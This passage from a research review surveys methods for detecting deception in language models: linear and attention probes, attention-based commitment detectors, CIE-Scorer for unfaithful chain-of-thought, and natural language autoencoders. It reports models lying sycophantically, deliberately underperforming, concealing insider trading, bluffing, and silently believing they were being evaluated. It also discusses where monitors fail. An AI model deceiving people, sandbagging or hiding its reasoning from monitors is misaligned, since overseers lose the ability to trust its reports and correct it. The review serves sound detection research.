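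Part of this trend may come from the examples, because larger models were better at producing deceptive arguments. Another model classified 66.5% of the responses from the smallest Qwen model as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the largest. Boxo and colleagues filtered out arguments that did not follow the instructions, but this may not have removed all of this difference.

They also removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in Qwen 14B. A probe can therefore work using any of many directions, and the model may use few of them or none.

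Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that asking for an incorrect argument may not produce true deception. A probe trained on such data could detect the request instead. *Rift* (2026) reports a probe for Qwen2.5-1.5B that separated lies from honest answers perfectly, even when trained on geography and tested on science or history. But each subject had only 12 facts, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt template. An attention head that copied the lying instruction to the last position would be enough to produce these scores.

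### Where truth probes fail

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how far a probe for one kind of truth works for others, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. They also used examples from earlier studies in which models concealed insider trading, deliberately underperformed on tests or lied in a role-play. Two further datasets were new:

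- **Sycophantic lying:** the model first answers a science or mathematics question on its own. It then sees the question again with a user's biography and preferred answer. The answer counts as a lie if the model switches to the user's choice.
- **Expectation-inverted lying:** the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements then count as lies because they violate what the user expects.

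AUROC measures a probe's performance as the chance that it scores a random example of lying above a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four and on some of the earlier examples, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on the two new datasets.

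A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance. The training data labelled true statements as lies, so the probe seems to have partly learned truth with the labels reversed.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a general direction exists even though training on a single kind of data does not find it. The similarity of two probes' directions almost perfectly predicted how well one would work on the other's data, provided the measure took account of how the activations vary:

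$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\;\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. The activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mostly along fewer than 100, so differences between probes in the other dimensions hardly affect their scores. This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

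Pandey had found fairly similar directions for sycophancy and factual lying. This is consistent with the poor transfer because Pandey compared wrong beliefs with right ones, regardless of how the model answered, while Ying and colleagues compared answers the model changed with answers it kept.

Training a model to be a chat assistant also affects how well probes transfer. A probe trained on four of the five kinds of statement scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.62 in the chat version. A probe that works on one version of a model may therefore do worse after the model is trained further.

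### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

Ying and colleagues also changed the model's activations along the directions they had found. Changes along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but changes along the general direction slightly reduced performance. They suggest that the general direction may play no part in making the model's outputs truthful, even though it works as a detector on every dataset.

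Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, compared the features that influence a probe's score with those that influence the next token. For each text, they built two attribution graphs, one ending at the probe and the other at the next token's logit. They then removed the features that appeared in only one graph, or in both. The table shows the results for two probes in Gemma-2-2B.

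| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Much of the toxicity score can disappear without changing the next token. This makes sense because a model can detect abuse in a text, such as a harassment report that quotes an abusive message, and still continue with a neutral word. The separation is weaker for truthfulness, the property closest to deception, because most of that score depends on features that also help produce the next token.

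Some of this contrast comes from the method itself, because it selects features by the graph in which they appear. The group found only in the token's graph is also nearly twice as large as the group found only in the probe's graph. The graphs hold attention constant, so the token's graph would miss a feature that affects the next token only by changing where heads attend. A signal that does not affect the next token could also still affect later ones.

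Palit and colleagues also found that one of the most informative features for truthfulness responds strongly to the names of cities and countries. Many false statements in the training data put a city in the wrong country, so the probe's score may partly reflect the subject matter of its dataset.

### Probes that learn where to read

Boxo and colleagues used only the last position because averaging over positions made their probes less accurate. Ying and colleagues averaged over the response because this worked best for them. An attention probe avoids choosing a fixed rule by learning a weight for each position:

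$$\text{score} = \sum_j a_j\, w^\top x_j + b, \qquad a_j = \operatorname{softmax}_j(q^\top x_j)$$

An attention probe works like a single attention head that uses the same query $q$ for every text and outputs one number. This helps when the evidence is in a short phrase. If one token out of 200 contributes 10 and the others contribute nothing, averaging over all the tokens gives 0.05, while an attention probe that puts 90% of its weight on that token gives 9.

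The weights $a_j$ don't explain the model, because $q$ and $w$ belong to the detector, and researchers train them on labelled examples after the model is finished. If the detector puts most of its weight on the word "transfer" in a trading report, the stream at that word helped to separate the labels. The model's heads may never have attended to that word, and earlier heads may have brought the information there from elsewhere in the text.

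The probe closely resembles the classifiers that Jain and Wallace studied, so their finding that very different weights can give the same score applies to it as well. To test whether the model uses a position, an experimenter has to intervene on the model, for example by blocking its heads from attending to that position, as Huan and colleagues did at the chat template.

### Attention as a sign of commitment

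A detector can also use the model's attention weights. *The Point of No Return* tested this in five settings where deception is advantageous but no prompt asks for it: bluffing in a card game, guiding someone through a maze, recommending investments for a commission, selling a used car and negotiating a job offer. The labels come from the state of each setting. In the card game, for example, a claim is labeled deceptive if it does not match the cards played.

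The researchers looked for the sentence at which a model's written reasoning commits it to deception. They stopped the reasoning after sentence $k$, generated 50 continuations and calculated the share $\hat p(k)$ that ended in deception. A sentence counts as a deceptive commitment if it raises this share by more than 30 percentage points:

$$\hat p(k) - \hat p(k-1) > 0.3$$

Depending on the model, 16 to 58% of the deceptive examples contained such a sentence, which appeared on average 57 to 67% of the way through the reasoning.

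The researchers then trained classifiers to recognise these sentences in four settings and tested them on the fifth. The attention features measure how the last token of a sentence divides its attention between that sentence and earlier text, how concentrated the attention is, and how both change between sentences. The table shows the average AUROC.

| Input to the classifier | GPT-OSS-20B | R1-Distill Llama-8B | R1-Distill Qwen-7B | R1-Distill Qwen-14B |
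|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the sentence | 0.482 | 0.491 | 0.544 | 0.542 |
| Final-layer activations | 0.645 | 0.705 | 0.714 | 0.653 |
| Attention | 0.673 | 0.641 | 0.729 | 0.707 |
| Attention and compressed activations | 0.708 | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.728 |

Detectors that use attention clearly transfer better than those that use wording, which perform close to chance. They also do better than detectors that use activations in three of the four models, but that comparison is uneven because the attention features summarise heads from every layer, while the activations come only from the last layer. Boxo and colleagues had found that deception was easier to detect in earlier layers than in the last ones.

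These features may detect decisions in general. Classifiers trained on attention features to find sentences that committed a model to honesty scored 0.660 to 0.711, about the same as for deception.

Some of the features also depend on how much text the model has written. One of them is the ratio

$$G = \frac{\bar A_{\text{current}}}{\bar A_{\text{current}} + \bar A_{\text{earlier}}}$$

where $\bar A$ is the average attention per token. Suppose a sentence of ten tokens receives 20% of the attention and all earlier text receives 80%. With 100 earlier tokens, $G$ is 0.71. With 1,000 earlier tokens it is 0.96, although the attention is divided in the same way. Since commitments tend to come in the second half of the reasoning, a classifier could gain some accuracy from length alone. A baseline that used only the length and position of each sentence would show how much.

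### Replacing heads at the point of commitment

The same study tested whether a small set of heads helps cause the commitment. For each deceptive sentence, the researchers generated an honest alternative from the same preceding text. They copied the activations of chosen heads from the honest sentence into the deceptive one, token by token, and measured how much the average probability of the deceptive sentence's tokens fell.

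They selected the heads using the card game alone, doubling the number of heads until the probability fell by at least half. This took 8 to 128 heads, under 10% of the total in every model. The table shows the average fall in the other settings. One control inserted activations from deceptive sentences in unrelated examples ("shuffled donors") into the same heads, and another inserted honest activations into random heads from the same layers.

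| Model | Heads replaced | Honest activations | Shuffled deceptive donors | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 4.1% | 52.8% | 18.7% | 12.8% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 3.3% | 48.2% | 20.6% | 10.4% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 0.8% | 30.7% | 21.0% | 4.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 8.3% | 77.3% | 69.1% | 31.4% |

The selected heads matter much more than random ones. But the shuffled donors, which contain no honest activations, produced about a third of the full effect in Qwen-7B and nearly nine-tenths in GPT-OSS-20B. Much of the fall in GPT-OSS-20B may therefore come from disrupting the heads.

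The difference between honest and shuffled donors is also hard to interpret, because the test measures the probability of one exact sentence, and activations from any other sentence would tend to favour other words. A stronger control would use a different deceptive sentence generated from the same preceding text.

A steering experiment avoids this problem by measuring what the model does next. The researchers added the average difference between honest and deceptive activations to the selected heads of Qwen-7B for the first 50 tokens after the chosen point. The share of continuations that ended in deception fell from 63.0% to 51.9%.

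Both experiments change heads' whole activations, so they do not separate routing from content. The study's predictor is based on routing, but neither experiment tests whether the shift in attention helps cause the deception. Because the honest and deceptive sentences follow the same text, an experimenter could test this by copying only the attention weights on that text and leaving the values unchanged.

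### Comparing written reasoning with an attribution graph

A model's written reasoning can be unfaithful, which means that it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, introduced a detector for this called CIE-Scorer. It works in five steps:

1. Select a few tokens in each sentence where the model was uncertain and where a different token would change what follows.
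2. Build a small attribution graph for the sentence from those tokens.
3. Turn the graph into a vector with a trained neural network.
4. Make a second vector for the sentence by averaging its layer-15 activations and passing the result through another trained network.
5. Connect the sentences into two networks, one for each kind of vector, and measure how much the networks differ.

A large difference counts as evidence of unfaithful reasoning. If $r_i$ is the vector for sentence $i$, its connection to a later sentence $j$ has the strength

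$$C_{ij} = \mathbb{1}[j = i+1] + \lambda \max\left(0, \cos(r_i, r_j)\right)$$

before scaling. The formula adds one if the sentences are adjacent and a further amount if their vectors are similar. It does not measure whether information flowed between them. Two similar sentences are connected even if no head moved anything from one to the other, and a conclusion may be only weakly connected to a dissimilar step that it depends on.

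The small attribution graphs do measure contributions, but their source features come only from the selected tokens of the same sentence, so they cannot show what the question or earlier reasoning contributed directly to that sentence. Attention is almost certainly frozen in these graphs. Shen and colleagues adopt the tracing method of Ameisen and colleagues, which reuses the original attention patterns, and the edges in their graphs have the same linear form.

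In Shen and colleagues' tests, the detector nonetheless beat all 11 alternatives on all four datasets, in both accuracy and F1 score. The tests used reasoning by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The table compares the detector with the best alternative on each measure.

| Dataset | CIE-Scorer accuracy | Best alternative | CIE-Scorer F1 | Best alternative |
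|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA (logic) | 69.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 78.0% | 68.0% | 71.5% | 67.3% |
| AQuA (mathematics) | 77.0% | 73.7% | 72.8% | 70.3% |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 78.0% | 70.2% | 79.7% | 76.2% |

Selecting tokens also cut memory use by about half compared with an earlier detector based on attribution graphs, which ran out of memory on two of the datasets.

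It is less clear that the attribution graphs cause the improvement. The comparison includes neither a simple probe trained on the same labels nor a version of CIE-Scorer that uses ordinary activations instead of the graphs. CIE-Scorer's networks learn from labelled examples to give unfaithful reasoning a larger difference, so they could use anything in the activations that separates the labels.

Transfer between datasets was mixed. On LogicQA, detectors trained on TruthfulQA achieved 90.5% of the F1 score of detectors trained on LogicQA. When either the training or the test data came from AQuA, this percentage was mostly below 50%.

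### The shortage of labelled deception

All these scores depend on labels. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that testing a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the field lacks such examples. They consider several workarounds and find them valuable but insufficient on their own.

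Ying and colleagues count a changed answer as a lie, which assumes that the model still holds its original view. But the user in their prompts claims expertise in the subject, which gives the model some reason to reconsider. Sun and colleagues found that the heads involved in persuasion also respond to good evidence, so some of the answers counted as lies may be changes of mind.

Labels that come from the state of a game have a different weakness. *The Point of No Return* counts a maze guide as deceptive whenever it recommends a move that is not on a shortest route, and acknowledges that this does not distinguish a deliberate detour from a poor choice. CIE-Scorer's labels come from people who judged the written reasoning, but people cannot tell from a text how the model computed its answer.

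One reply is that a monitor can be useful even if nobody knows the mechanism behind its signal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a similarly practical view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda helped write. The team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving problems directly and measuring progress empirically.

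This reply makes the labelling problem more important. Without a known mechanism, the main reason to trust a monitor is its performance on labelled examples, which Smith and colleagues consider lacking. Knowing the mechanism could help with untested cases. If researchers knew that a probe detects an instruction to lie that a head has copied from the prompt, they could predict that it would miss a lie nobody asked for. But confirming that a mechanism produces deception also requires some examples of deception.

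### Turning activations into text

A probe can detect only the property its training labels describe. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that needs no such labels. One language model turns an activation $x$ into a written description, and another produces a reconstruction $\hat x$ from that description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, and reinforcement learning trains them together to make $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible.

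Researchers at Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and independent methods supported these findings. In a separate test, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, and those with access to the descriptions did better than those without.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret, so a description could contain a false statement and still help reconstruct the activation. Even a correct description, like a probe's score, shows only that information was present at one position. If a description mentions a belief about being tested, it does not show that a later head read that information or that it changed the answer.

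Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic is investing in monitors that read activations because written reasoning may become a less reliable guide as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy activation monitors. The interpretability team also helps investigate unwanted behaviour by AI systems, such as attempts to cover up disallowed actions, and these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.
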